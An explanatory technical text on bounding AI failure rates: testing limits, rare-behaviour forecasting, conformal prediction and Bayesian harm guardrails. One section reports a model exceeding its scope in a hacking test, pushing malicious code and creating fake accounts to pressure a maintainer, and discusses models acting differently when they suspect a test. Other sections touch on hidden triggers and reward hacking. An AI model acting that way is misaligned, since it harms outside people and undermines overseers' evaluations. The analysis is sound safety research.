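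The supplier can tolerate 100 wrong decisions in 100,000, a rate of 0.1%, so 3,000 tests without an error would lower the limit to that rate. About 3,500 would leave some room for bad luck during the year. These figures hold only if the firm chooses the system before the test. If it tries 1,000 versions on the same cases and releases one that passes them all, N is 1,000 and the limit rises to about 9.9/n.

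Rare failures take many more tests to rule out. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure, and a system that fails at exactly that rate would still fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. The ceiling for a disaster with 1,000 deaths is one in ten million a year. If a system handles a billion requests a year and one bad response could cause such a disaster, the chance of failure has to be below about 10^−16 per request to meet that ceiling. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 × 10^16 requests without a failure, or 30 million years of use.

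Software engineers faced this problem long before large language models. The usual target for a failure that could destroy an airliner is less than one in a billion flight hours. Three billion hours of testing would take about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could confirm such a low failure rate with a feasible amount of testing. One proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and fail independently, they would very rarely fail together. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming independence at such low failure rates would require the same infeasible amount of testing.

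Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used a Bayesian argument to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If someone with almost no prior knowledge of a program watches it run for some period without a failure, they should give it only about an even chance of running for another period of the same length without one. By the same reasoning, a system that has passed three million tests without a failure has about a 0.3% chance of getting through a billion uses without one. Higher confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the simplicity of the design or the track record of similar systems.

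### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testers of language models can learn more from each test than whether the system passed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate a query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response shows some unwanted behaviour. If asked how to make chlorine gas, a model might refuse 9,999 times in 10,000 and comply once. A test with one response per query would probably miss this, but 100,000 such queries would almost certainly produce at least one harmful response.

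The method extrapolates from the most dangerous test queries to more dangerous ones that the test did not include. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that a transformed elicitation probability has one of these, the Gumbel shape. Under that assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by roughly the same factor. They estimate this factor from the ten highest values in the test.

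Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0006%, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 0.012%. The negative natural logarithms are about 12 and 9, so the tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm by 0.75. If the next two tenfold increases do the same, the logarithm falls to 6.75 and then to about 5.1. The forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is about 0.6%, a thousand times the figure for 100 queries.

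Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings they tried for this quantity, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test queries. A smaller experiment sampled whole responses and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

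These are good forecasts, but they are not bounds, because a sample of 1,000 queries cannot confirm that the tail keeps the same shape out to one in a billion. For example, a model could have a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes it comply every time and that appears in one query in ten million. The ten highest values in the test would almost certainly come from ordinary queries, so the line through them would show no sign of the trigger, even though the phrase would appear about 100 times in a billion uses.

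Jones and colleagues checked deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test, which is three tenfold steps. They suggest that reaching billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The line does get only slightly longer, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires the assumption to hold over six tenfold steps, and nobody has checked the last three. Jones and colleagues also drew test and deployment queries from the same distribution, so their results don't cover users who change what they ask.

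### Users and optimisers change the data

A test result applies to deployment only to the extent that the cases overlap. If no kind of case is more than c times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most c times the rate in testing. Suppose the supplier's system always approves a dangerous precursor when it comes as part of a cleaning kit, and one test order in 10,000 is for such a kit. A test of 3,000 orders has a 74% chance of finding no failures, and the resulting 0.1% limit on the failure rate is correct for the distribution of test orders. If buyers then discover the flaw and such orders rise to one in 100, the system makes 1,000 wrong approvals a year. Here c is 100, which the firm could not have learned from the test.

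Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will be a fair guide to future ones, and for many kinds of risk they may be. But they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and that users may find new applications as its abilities grow. Developers can run small trials with real users or keep measuring after release, and some learning algorithms test for such a shift. But monitoring reveals new attacks only after the developer has deployed the system.

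Training can shift the data even if users behave as before. Developers often train a reward model, which learns from examples to score an AI system's behaviour, and then train the system to get high scores. The resulting policy, the system's way of choosing actions, favours whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proves that a reward model with low test error can still produce a policy with high regret, meaning one that performs much worse than the best policy.

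For example, suppose a system can give 1,000 responses, and the reward model scores 999 of them correctly. It gives the remaining response the top score of 1, although its true value is 0. If that response makes up one in 10,000 of the test examples, the average test error is 0.0001. But a policy that maximises the score may choose this response every time, earning none of the available true reward.

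The same paper proves that a sufficiently low test error does guarantee low regret. In the example, suppose each response makes up one in 1,000 test examples. If the average error is below 0.00001, no score is wrong by more than 0.01, so the policy loses at most 0.02. But the required error depends on how well the data cover the responses, and for any fixed test error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the system's original behaviour, but the paper shows that similar problems can persist with it. An absolute bound on the reward model's test error therefore does not give even a relative guarantee for the policy unless the developer also knows something about coverage.

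### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it can tell it is in a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models hacking challenges on simulated networks while the models had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code.

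AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such attacks were. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports the results for eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason in the models' written reasoning when they did not.

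| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
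| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that the challenge was testing their alignment, or whether they would act as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests improved training may have contributed.

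Both explanations fit the data. The newer models attacked less in these scenarios, but the experiment does not show that suspicion caused the drop. Training might have made the models more careful about what they are allowed to do, and that care might also have made them more likely to suspect a test. The experiment also does not show how often the newer models would attack in a situation with no signs of a test.

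More test runs of the same kind would not rule out attacks in deployment. If a model made no attacks in 300 independent runs, the 3/n rule would put its attack rate below 1%, and three million runs would put it below one in a million. But a model that attacks only when it sees no sign of a test would pass all of them, because cases without such signs never appear in the test. No finite factor c therefore limits how much more common those cases are in deployment than in testing.

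Suspicion can also raise the measured attack rate. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might attack more freely when it seems that nobody can get hurt. Its 32% attack rate would then overstate the rate in real use. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is weak evidence of restraint, because its reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, and it might attack if those barriers were lower.

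The form of a test can affect its result. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence into Mythos 5's notes on its earlier work, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. When asked directly, the model more often said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope as the evidence grew. But when it resumed the task with all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every run. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three runs in 25. A safety test made up of direct questions would therefore have misrepresented how the model acts.

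Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the task the same, varying how much it looks like a test, and comparing the attack rates. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user cheema complains that the company has published too little such evidence. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of its models during its audits, it found signs that awareness of being in a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that these figures give neither the direction nor the size of the effect, so a reader cannot tell how much to adjust the test results. For now, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model believed the situation was simulated.

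## Conformal prediction on exchangeable and arbitrary data

Conformal prediction adjusts a system's output to meet an error target chosen in advance, whereas the 3/n rule measures the failure rate of a finished system. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and bounds the probability that the set leaves out the right one. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in their 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The original guarantee requires exchangeable data, but a newer version holds for any sequence of cases.

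### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the chemical supplier has a model that estimates how likely each order is to be harmless, to need a licence check or to be dangerous. For each new order, the firm wants a set of labels that contains the right one at least 90% of the time. Split conformal prediction produces such sets in four steps.

1. The firm sets aside 99 past orders that chemists have labelled and that played no part in training the model. These orders are the calibration set.
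2. It gives each of them a nonconformity score, which is higher when the right label fits the model's prediction badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold.
4. For a new order, it works out the score that each possible label would have, and keeps every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

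If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every label that the model gives a probability of at least 20%. An order with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% gets two labels, and an order with 90%, 6% and 4% gets one. The firm could process single-label orders automatically and send the rest to a chemist.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. The score of the new order's right label and the 99 calibration scores make 100 scores. If the orders are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100 (largest). The set misses the right label only when the new score is above the 90th smallest calibration score, which means its rank is between 91 and 100. The probability of a miss is therefore 10%, or possibly less if there are ties.

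With n calibration scores and an error target of α, the threshold is the score whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If there are no ties, this gives

> 1 − α ≤ average coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where coverage is the probability that the set contains the right label. For 99 scores and a 10% target, average coverage therefore lies between 90% and 91%. (It is exactly 90% here, because the rank needs no rounding.) If the formula asks for a rank above n, the only safe choice is to include every label. A 10% target needs at least nine calibration orders, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999.

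Like the 3/n rule, this gives an absolute bound. The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so a bad model still gets 90% coverage, but its larger sets mean more orders go to the chemists. The proof does assume that the new order and the calibration orders are exchangeable, and distribution shift can break that assumption.

### What the 90% averages over

The 90% figure is marginal coverage, an average over new orders and over all the calibration sets the firm might have drawn. The firm has only one calibration set. If those 99 orders were unusually easy to predict, the threshold is too low, and coverage stays below 90% for as long as the firm uses that threshold.

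When the data are i.i.d., the coverage from one calibration set follows a known distribution, which Dietrich and colleagues use in their comparison of methods. For 99 calibration scores and a 10% target error rate, it is the beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets of this size give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give less than 85%.

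A larger calibration set reduces the variation in coverage. With 9,999 scores, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 percentage points. The firm could also choose a higher threshold. If it takes the 95th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th, about 97% of calibration sets give at least 90% coverage. This is a PAC guarantee, but the higher threshold makes the prediction sets larger.

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, tested conformal prediction on a toy problem where a failure occurs when the sum of an observed number and a hidden one passes a threshold. They built many predictors from different training sets, each using only the observed number to predict failure, with an error target of 5%. The predictors met the target on average, but many individual ones missed it. For real robots they prefer a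 PAC-Bayes bound, which holds with high probability for the particular training set used but needs much more data. For a drone flying among obstacles, they used 20,000 simulated environments to guarantee that at most 12.8% of failure predictions would be wrong, and the actual rate in simulation was 10.1%. This guarantee assumes that the environments are i.i.d.

Dietrich and colleagues compared conformal prediction with other methods on the same data. They simulated an oscillator that can behave chaotically, drew a region meant to contain its future states, and used each method to bound the share of states outside it. The simplest method was a holdout test, which counts failures as the 3/n rule does. With 1,500 samples and a one-in-a-billion chance of an invalid bound, the holdout test bounded the share at 2.26% and conformal prediction at 2.80%. With 15,000 samples, the bounds were 0.73%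 and 0.84%. Conformal prediction does worse here because its error target has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. To use the observed number of failures, the proof has to cover every number that could have occurred.

The study also tested scenario optimisation, which discards the worst samples and fits the smallest possible region around the rest. With matching settings, it produces the same region as conformal prediction. All three methods assumed i.i.d. data in this study. The original region's error was already well below the 5% target. Conformal calibration on 1,047 samples shrank the region by 3.2 units of volume to bring its error up towards the target, while scenario optimisation shrank it by only 0.2. A developer whose system is already better than required would do better to measure its error with a holdout test and leave the system unchanged.

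Marginal coverage also averages over kinds of input. Suppose 90% of the supplier's orders come from universities and 10% from new online customers. Sets that always contain the right label for universities and never for new customers have 90% coverage. The usual remedy, Mondrian conformal prediction, calibrates each group separately so that the rank argument applies within each one. Somebody has to choose the groups in advance, and each group needs enough calibration data of its own. The firm can't calibrate for each individual order, because no past order matches a new one in every detail.

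For safety, the most useful way to group cases is often by their true outcome. In the toy problem of Farid and colleagues, when failures make up 12.5% of cases, the predictor with the fewest total errors never predicts a failure, so it is right 87.5% of the time but misses every failure. Calibrating on failures alone avoids this.

### A warning system from 50 dangerous cases

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) builds warning systems for drivers and robots in this way. In the driving version, existing software predicts where nearby cars will go, and each situation is scored by the predicted distance to the nearest one. The designers collect the scores of past situations that turned out to be dangerous. In a new situation, the system warns the driver unless the predicted distance is larger than in nearly all of those dangerous cases.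 With 19 such cases, a system that warns unless the distance is larger than in all 19 will miss one danger in 20, by the rank argument.

The driving system was tested on recordings from Boston and Singapore, with 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration, and on a second data set from the ride-hailing company Lyft, with about 50. The share of dangers missed was within one or two percentage points of the target, and on the first data set well under 1% of safe situations set off a false alarm. The second application warned when a robot arm was about to fail to pick up an object. With a 5% target, the system missed 5% of failures and gave false alarms on 11% of successful attempts. With a 10% target, it missed 10% and gave false alarms on 4%.

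Luo and colleagues then replaced the robot's score with random noise. The system still missed no more failures than the target allowed, but it gave false alarms on 90% to 95% of successful attempts. A designer who checked only the guarantee could not tell this system from the working one.

Too few dangerous examples have a similar effect. Luo and colleagues prove that if a system uses only the order of the scores, has T dangerous examples and misses at most a share ε of dangers, it must give false alarms on at least 1 − (T + 1)ε of safe cases. With nine examples and a 5% target, this lower bound is half of safe cases.

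They argue that conformal prediction needs far less data than PAC learning, with the number of examples growing as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Their PAC figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 600 dangerous cases for a 5% limit on missed dangers with 95% confidence, even if a fixed system catches them all. But Hoeffding's inequality is loose when errors are rare. The arithmetic behind the 3/n rule shows that, with 95% confidence, a system will miss at most 5% of dangers if it stays silent only when a situation looks safer than all of 59 dangerous cases. Conformal prediction therefore reduces the requirement from 59 cases to 19, and it does so by giving up the confidence level.

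The weaker assumption is a more solid advantage. Luo and colleagues assume that each new dangerous situation is exchangeable with the calibration cases, but the new situations may depend on one another, as successive moments of one drive do. Dangerous situations may also become more or less common, because the calibration uses only dangerous ones. But the guarantee covers each situation separately and does not limit how failures cluster. A driver who meets one dangerous situation in a lifetime has a 5% chance of getting no warning. A large fleet would also miss 5% of warnings on average, but the misses could all happen on the same foggy morning.

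Luo and colleagues report that failures did not cluster much in practice. Over 100 random splits of the Lyft data with a parameter of 6%, the miss rate had a variance of 0.0014, or a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. That is large next to 6%, but no more than chance would produce with so few dangerous cases. However, they took one trajectory from each scene and shuffled the data before every split, which would hide any clustering in time. The shuffling also guaranteed that the calibration and test cases were exchangeable. The experiments therefore confirm the theorem and its usefulness, but they don't show that a system calibrated in Boston would meet its target elsewhere.

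The supplier could calibrate on dangerous orders in the same way, and it would need at least 999 of them to limit missed dangers to 0.1%. If chemists invented these orders because real ones were scarce, the invented orders might look quite different from those of a buyer trying to avoid detection.

### Calibrating a change of policy

A new system can break exchangeability by acting differently from the old one that produced the data. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, propose a way to limit that change. They assume that the designer already has a safe policy, meaning one whose average loss is within the chosen limit, and a record of what happened when it was in use. The new policy can come from any training method. Their combined policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

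> min(new policy's probability, β × safe policy's probability)

If the safe policy takes an action 1% of the time and the new policy takes it 40% of the time, β = 5 caps that probability at 5% before rescaling. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

Prinster and colleagues choose β using only the record from the safe policy. They estimate the combined policy's loss by averaging the recorded losses, weighting each by how much likelier the combined policy is than the safe policy to take the recorded action. As a precaution, they add one imaginary case with the worst possible loss to the average. They then start from the smallest β and raise it as long as the estimate stays within the limit.

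The theorem bounds the expected loss by the limit plus a term for instability, which measures how much β would change if one data point were replaced. With a limit of 20%, a maximum loss of 1 and an average relative change of 5% in β, the bound is 24%. The theorem requires that the distribution of situations in which the policy acts stay the same, and that the designer be able to compute the probability of each action under both policies. It also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments use estimates.

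In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial task modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, the share of proposals that broke the task's constraints quickly rose above 80%. Control let the designers limit that share, and a limit somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such a high limit makes sense when a bad proposal wastes only one evaluation.

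The bound is absolute, but it depends on a comparison with a safe policy. The designer knows that policy's loss and limits how far the new policy can move away from it. For the supplier, the safe policy might be its present procedure, in which chemists review every order. The supplier would then need evidence that this procedure itself keeps the loss within the bound, and it would still have no protection if the buyers changed.

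*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) applies the rank argument to the decision to deploy. Each case is now a whole trained controller for an industrial process, and a controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of a specified mix of operating conditions. A separate model uses stress-test results to predict the risk that the controller is unsafe, and calibration on 500 other controllers supplies a margin for error. The rule deploys the controller if the predicted risk plus the margin is at most 5%, and rejects it if the predicted risk alone is above 5%. In between, the rule abstains and a conventional controller runs the process.

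Jang and colleagues tested the rule in simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. The rule reached a definite decision on 88.6% of controllers. Of the controllers it deployed, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The unsafe share rose to 19.4% when the operating conditions differed from the specified mix by 30%, and regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2%.

The theorem guarantees at most a 10% probability that a controller is both unsafe and deployed, whereas the 4.4% is a share of deployed controllers only. If the rule deployed one controller in five, half of those could be unsafe without breaking the bound. If fewer than 10% of all controllers were unsafe, a firm could deploy every controller and still meet the bound.

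The theorem also assumes that the new controller is exchangeable with the 500 in the calibration set, which came from repeated training runs of 18 configurations. A manufacturer producing many variants of one design might satisfy this assumption, but picking the most promising variant would violate it. A developer deciding whether to release the first model of a new kind does not have 500 comparable models to calibrate on.

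### Coverage on any sequence

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for data that change over time. It keeps the prediction sets but replaces the fixed error target in the threshold formula with a working level that moves after every round. When a set misses the right label, the level falls and later sets get larger. When a set contains the right label, the level rises slightly and later sets get smaller. In symbols,

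> next level = level + γ × (α − miss)

where α is the long-run target, γ is the step size, and "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right label and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. One miss and nine successes leave it where it was.

The bound follows from adding up these changes. Over T rounds the intermediate levels cancel, which leaves

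> average miss rate − α = (first level − last level) / (γT)

The level also stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When the level is 0 or below, the set contains every label, so it cannot miss and the level rises. When the level is 1 or above, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls.

With a starting level of 0.1, a step size γ of 0.01 and T = 10,000 rounds, the first level minus the last is between −0.91 and 0.11. Dividing by γT = 100 shows that the average miss rate is less than one percentage point from 10%. The number of misses is between 909 and 1,011 on every possible sequence, including one that an adversary chooses.

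This guarantee limits the miss rate itself, without a comparator, and assumes nothing about the data, so it doesn't fit neatly with either relative guarantees or absolute bounds that depend on the world. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem applies to learners that must choose one label for each case. A conformal predictor can output a set of labels, and a set that contains every label is correct whatever the data.

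A prediction set that contains every label is useless, even though it always contains the true one. A procedure that returned every label in nine rounds out of ten, and none in the tenth, would have exactly 90% coverage without using the data. Adaptive conformal inference does something similar when its model is bad enough.

Suppose the supplier uses it with a target of 0.1%, a starting level of 0.1% and the same step size. The bound allows at most 101 misses in 100,000 orders, whatever the buyers do, and a slightly lower target would keep the firm under its ceiling of 100. This requires no evidence about the orders. However, one early miss lowers the level to about −0.9%, and each success raises it by only 0.001 percentage points, so for roughly the next 900 orders the set contains every label and a chemist has to decide. With a bad enough model, the chemists would decide almost every order.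 Each order sent to a chemist counts as a success under the bound, even if the chemist gets it wrong.

The procedure also requires the correct label after every round, but the supplier learns the label only when a chemist reviews the order. The harmful misses are among the orders that go through automatically. The supplier could have chemists check those orders afterwards, but that would leave very little of the work automated.

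Misses can also cluster. With the 10% target, a buyer could place 900 very easy orders, which would raise the level from 0.1 to about 1 and shrink the sets until they were almost empty. The buyer could then cause about 110 misses in a row before the sets again contained every label. The miss rate over all these orders would be about 11%, which the bound allows.

### Coverage and low regret are different properties

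*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) generalizes this cancelling of the intermediate levels. It studies learners that adjust a number after each round by a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The gradient is the slope of the loss at the learner's current value. A sequence of the learner's values is in gradient equilibrium if the average of these slopes goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

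If the step size η stays constant, the average gradient over T rounds equals the learner's first value minus its last, divided by ηT. The average gradient therefore tends to zero, which is gradient equilibrium, exactly when the learner's value grows more slowly than the number of rounds. With squared error, this means that forecast errors average out to zero in the long run. With the loss used to estimate quantiles, it means that the prediction sets reach their target coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that adaptive conformal inference is gradient descent on this quantile loss.

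Neither low regret nor this property implies the other. Suppose the numbers in the guessing game alternate between 0 and 1, so that the best fixed guess, 0.5, has a squared error of 0.25 per round. A forecaster who guesses 0.5 before every 0 and 1.5 before every 1 has the same squared error, and so has no regret, but every guess is too high by 0.5. Another forecaster, who guesses 1 before every 0 and 0 before every 1, is right on average but has a squared error of 1 per round, four times that of the best fixed guess.

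Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the first problem can occur with any data that vary, because some sequence of forecasts always has zero regret and an average error at least as large as the data's standard deviation. They also show the second problem with ordinary gradient descent on random numbers, where a constant step size removes the bias but leaves some regret in every round.

A safety case that needs both low regret and a limit on the long-run miss rate therefore needs a proof of each. Some later versions of adaptive conformal inference also have regret bounds.

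Gradient equilibrium can also extend the long-run guarantee to groups without assuming exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues adjusted a model that predicted how long patients would stay in a Boston hospital, so that its errors would average to zero for each ethnic group and each marital status. As before, this requires learning each patient's actual length of stay, and the guarantee doesn't cover the first few patients in a group.

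### From prediction sets to actions

A robot has to act, and a complete set of possible futures doesn't tell it what to do. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore apply the same kind of update directly to decisions. A control setting determines how aggressive the system is. After each step, the setting moves in proportion to the target loss minus the loss that occurred, so a bad outcome makes the system more cautious. The average loss after t steps is at most

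> target + ((first setting − safe setting)/η + K) / t

where η is the step size and losses lie between 0 and 1. If the first setting is 1 above the safe one, η is 0.1 and K is 20, the average loss after 1,000 steps is at most three percentage points above the target.

The bound again holds for any sequence of events, but the safe setting and K introduce an assumption about the world. Lekeufack and colleagues require that whenever the system keeps its setting at or below the safe one for K steps, its average loss over those steps is within the target. Prediction sets automatically meet this requirement because a set can include every possible outcome. For actions, whether it holds depends on the environment, and it fails if no available action is safe enough.

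The assumption is easy to believe in one of the simulations, where a robot picked items off a conveyor belt that could always be slowed. Failed grasps became more common as the belt sped up. Over 1,000 runs, the controller kept the average share of failed grasps at the 5% target, while two standard learning algorithms exceeded it. A failed grasp does little harm, so it makes sense to control the average.

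Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy area, using the recorded movements of real pedestrians from one video. One planner used adaptive conformal inference to draw regions where people might be, and tried to keep the robot out of them. The robot took about 25 to 27 seconds to cross and collided with someone at every step size they tried. Sometimes the regions grew too slowly for the robot to swerve in time. At other times they grew until no path was left, so the robot stopped and pedestrians walked into it. A region that covers every possibility is always a safe prediction, but here it made the robot stand still when that was unsafe.

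Their own controller crossed in 16 to 20 seconds and avoided collisions at three of the four step sizes. It aimed for an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. At the smallest step size, the average was 3.3 metres, but the robot still collided. A planner that ignored pedestrians also collided, with an average distance of 4.1 metres, about twice the target.

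## Bayesian harm bounds and realizability

The conformal controllers limit average loss, so a collision can still happen at any particular step. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proposes estimating the probability of harm before each action and blocking the action if the estimate is too high. Nobody knows the true probability of harm, so the method compares the predictions of many theories about the world. The paper proves that a suitably cautious estimate is an upper bound on the true probability, provided that one of the theories is true.

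Suppose the supplier's chemists write down 100 theories of how people who want to misuse chemicals place their orders. Each theory gives a probability for any sequence of orders and other evidence, and a probability that approving a particular order will lead to harm. The chemists assign each theory a prior probability of 1%. As evidence comes in, Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the theories that predicted it best. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

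### Choosing a cautious theory

The obvious estimate, an average of the theories' predictions weighted by the posterior, can be far too low. Suppose a theory with 90% of the posterior predicts a 0.1% risk from an order, and a theory with the other 10% predicts a 40% risk. The average is about 4%, but if the less probable theory is true, the real risk is about ten times as high. Using the highest prediction of all 100 theories would avoid this error, but the firm could then approve almost nothing, because nearly every order would be too risky according to at least one theory.

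For i.i.d. data, Cohen and colleagues multiply each theory's posterior by the probability of harm that the theory predicts, and use the prediction of the theory with the largest product. Here the products are 0.0009 and 0.04, so the estimate is 40%. They prove that after some finite number of observations, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm, because i.i.d. data eventually make the true theory the most probable. A less probable theory can then have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm than the true theory does.

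The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed. On average, each observation raises the log-odds of the true theory against a rival by the relative entropy, which measures how much their predictions differ. If the true theory gives an event a 50% chance and the rival gives it 51%, the relative entropy is only 0.0002. If the rival started with 100 times the true theory's prior, the true theory would need about 23,000 observations to become as probable as the rival.

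Until then, the estimate can be too low. For example, if the true theory has 10% of the posterior and predicts a 30% risk, while a rival has 90% and predicts a 5% risk, the estimate is 5% because the rival has the larger product of posterior probability and predicted risk.

### A bound that holds at every step

The second theorem doesn't need i.i.d. data, so the theories can describe buyers who react to the supplier's earlier decisions. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm that any of these theories predicts. Let δ be the allowed probability of failure. If

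> α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm for every action at every step. With a prior of 0.01 on the true theory and a δ of 0.05, α must be below 0.0005.

The proof shows that the true theory's posterior is unlikely ever to fall that far. Let W be 1 divided by this posterior, so W starts at 100 in the supplier's case. Misleading evidence raises W, but W cannot rise on average.

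For example, suppose a coin is fair according to the true theory but lands heads 90% of the time according to its only rival, and each theory has a posterior of 50%. W is then 2. If the coin lands heads, the true theory's posterior falls to about 36% and W rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, the posterior rises to about 83% and W falls to 1.2. Both results are equally likely because the coin is fair, so the expected value of W after the flip is the average of 2.8 and 1.2, which is 2.

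The same thing happens with any number of theories. By Bayes' rule, the new W is the probability of the observation averaged over all the theories, divided by the true theory's old posterior times the probability it gave the observation. To find the expected value of the new W, we multiply its value for each possible observation by that observation's true probability, which cancels the same factor in the denominator. The numerators add up to at most 1 over all observations, so the expected value is at most 1 divided by the old posterior, which is the old W. This makes W a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average.

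Ville's inequality (1939) limits how high such a quantity is likely to climb. If the quantity is never negative and starts at 100, the probability that it ever reaches 2,000 is at most 100/2,000, or 5%. Cohen and colleagues compare W to a share price. If the price had more than a 5% chance of rising twentyfold, an investor could buy at 100, wait to sell at 2,000 and make a profit on average, which is impossible if the price never rises on average.

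So with at least 95% probability, the true theory's posterior stays above 0.0005 forever. The rule then always keeps the true theory, so the highest prediction among the theories it keeps is at least as high as the true theory's.

Cohen and colleagues also show that the limit on the posterior can't be improved much. Suppose the true theory assigns the first observation a 5% chance, a rival theory assigns it 100%, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. If that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior drops from 0.01 to about 0.0005 and stays there.

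This is an absolute bound, and it applies to each action separately. If the supplier blocks every order with an estimated risk above 0.1%, it should expect at most 100 harmful approvals in 100,000 orders, as long as the bound holds. The bound doesn't limit wrong refusals. Capping the chance of a disaster at one in ten million would also require a much smaller δ, because the guardrail may miss a disaster whenever the bound fails. Setting δ to one in ten million would lower the limit on α to one in a billion.

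### The cost of a small prior

Someone has to choose α without knowing which theory is true, and so without knowing its prior. The choice is easy with 100 equally probable theories. With a richer class, the true theory may have a very small prior, and a smaller α lets more theories into the group. The table shows the limit on α for a δ of 0.05, and the largest number of theories the group could contain if the leading theory has half the posterior.

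| Prior on the true theory | α must be below | Most theories in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0005 | About 1,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000005 | About 140,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00000005 | About 14 million |
| 1 in 2^100 | About 4 × 10^−32 | About 2 × 10^31 |

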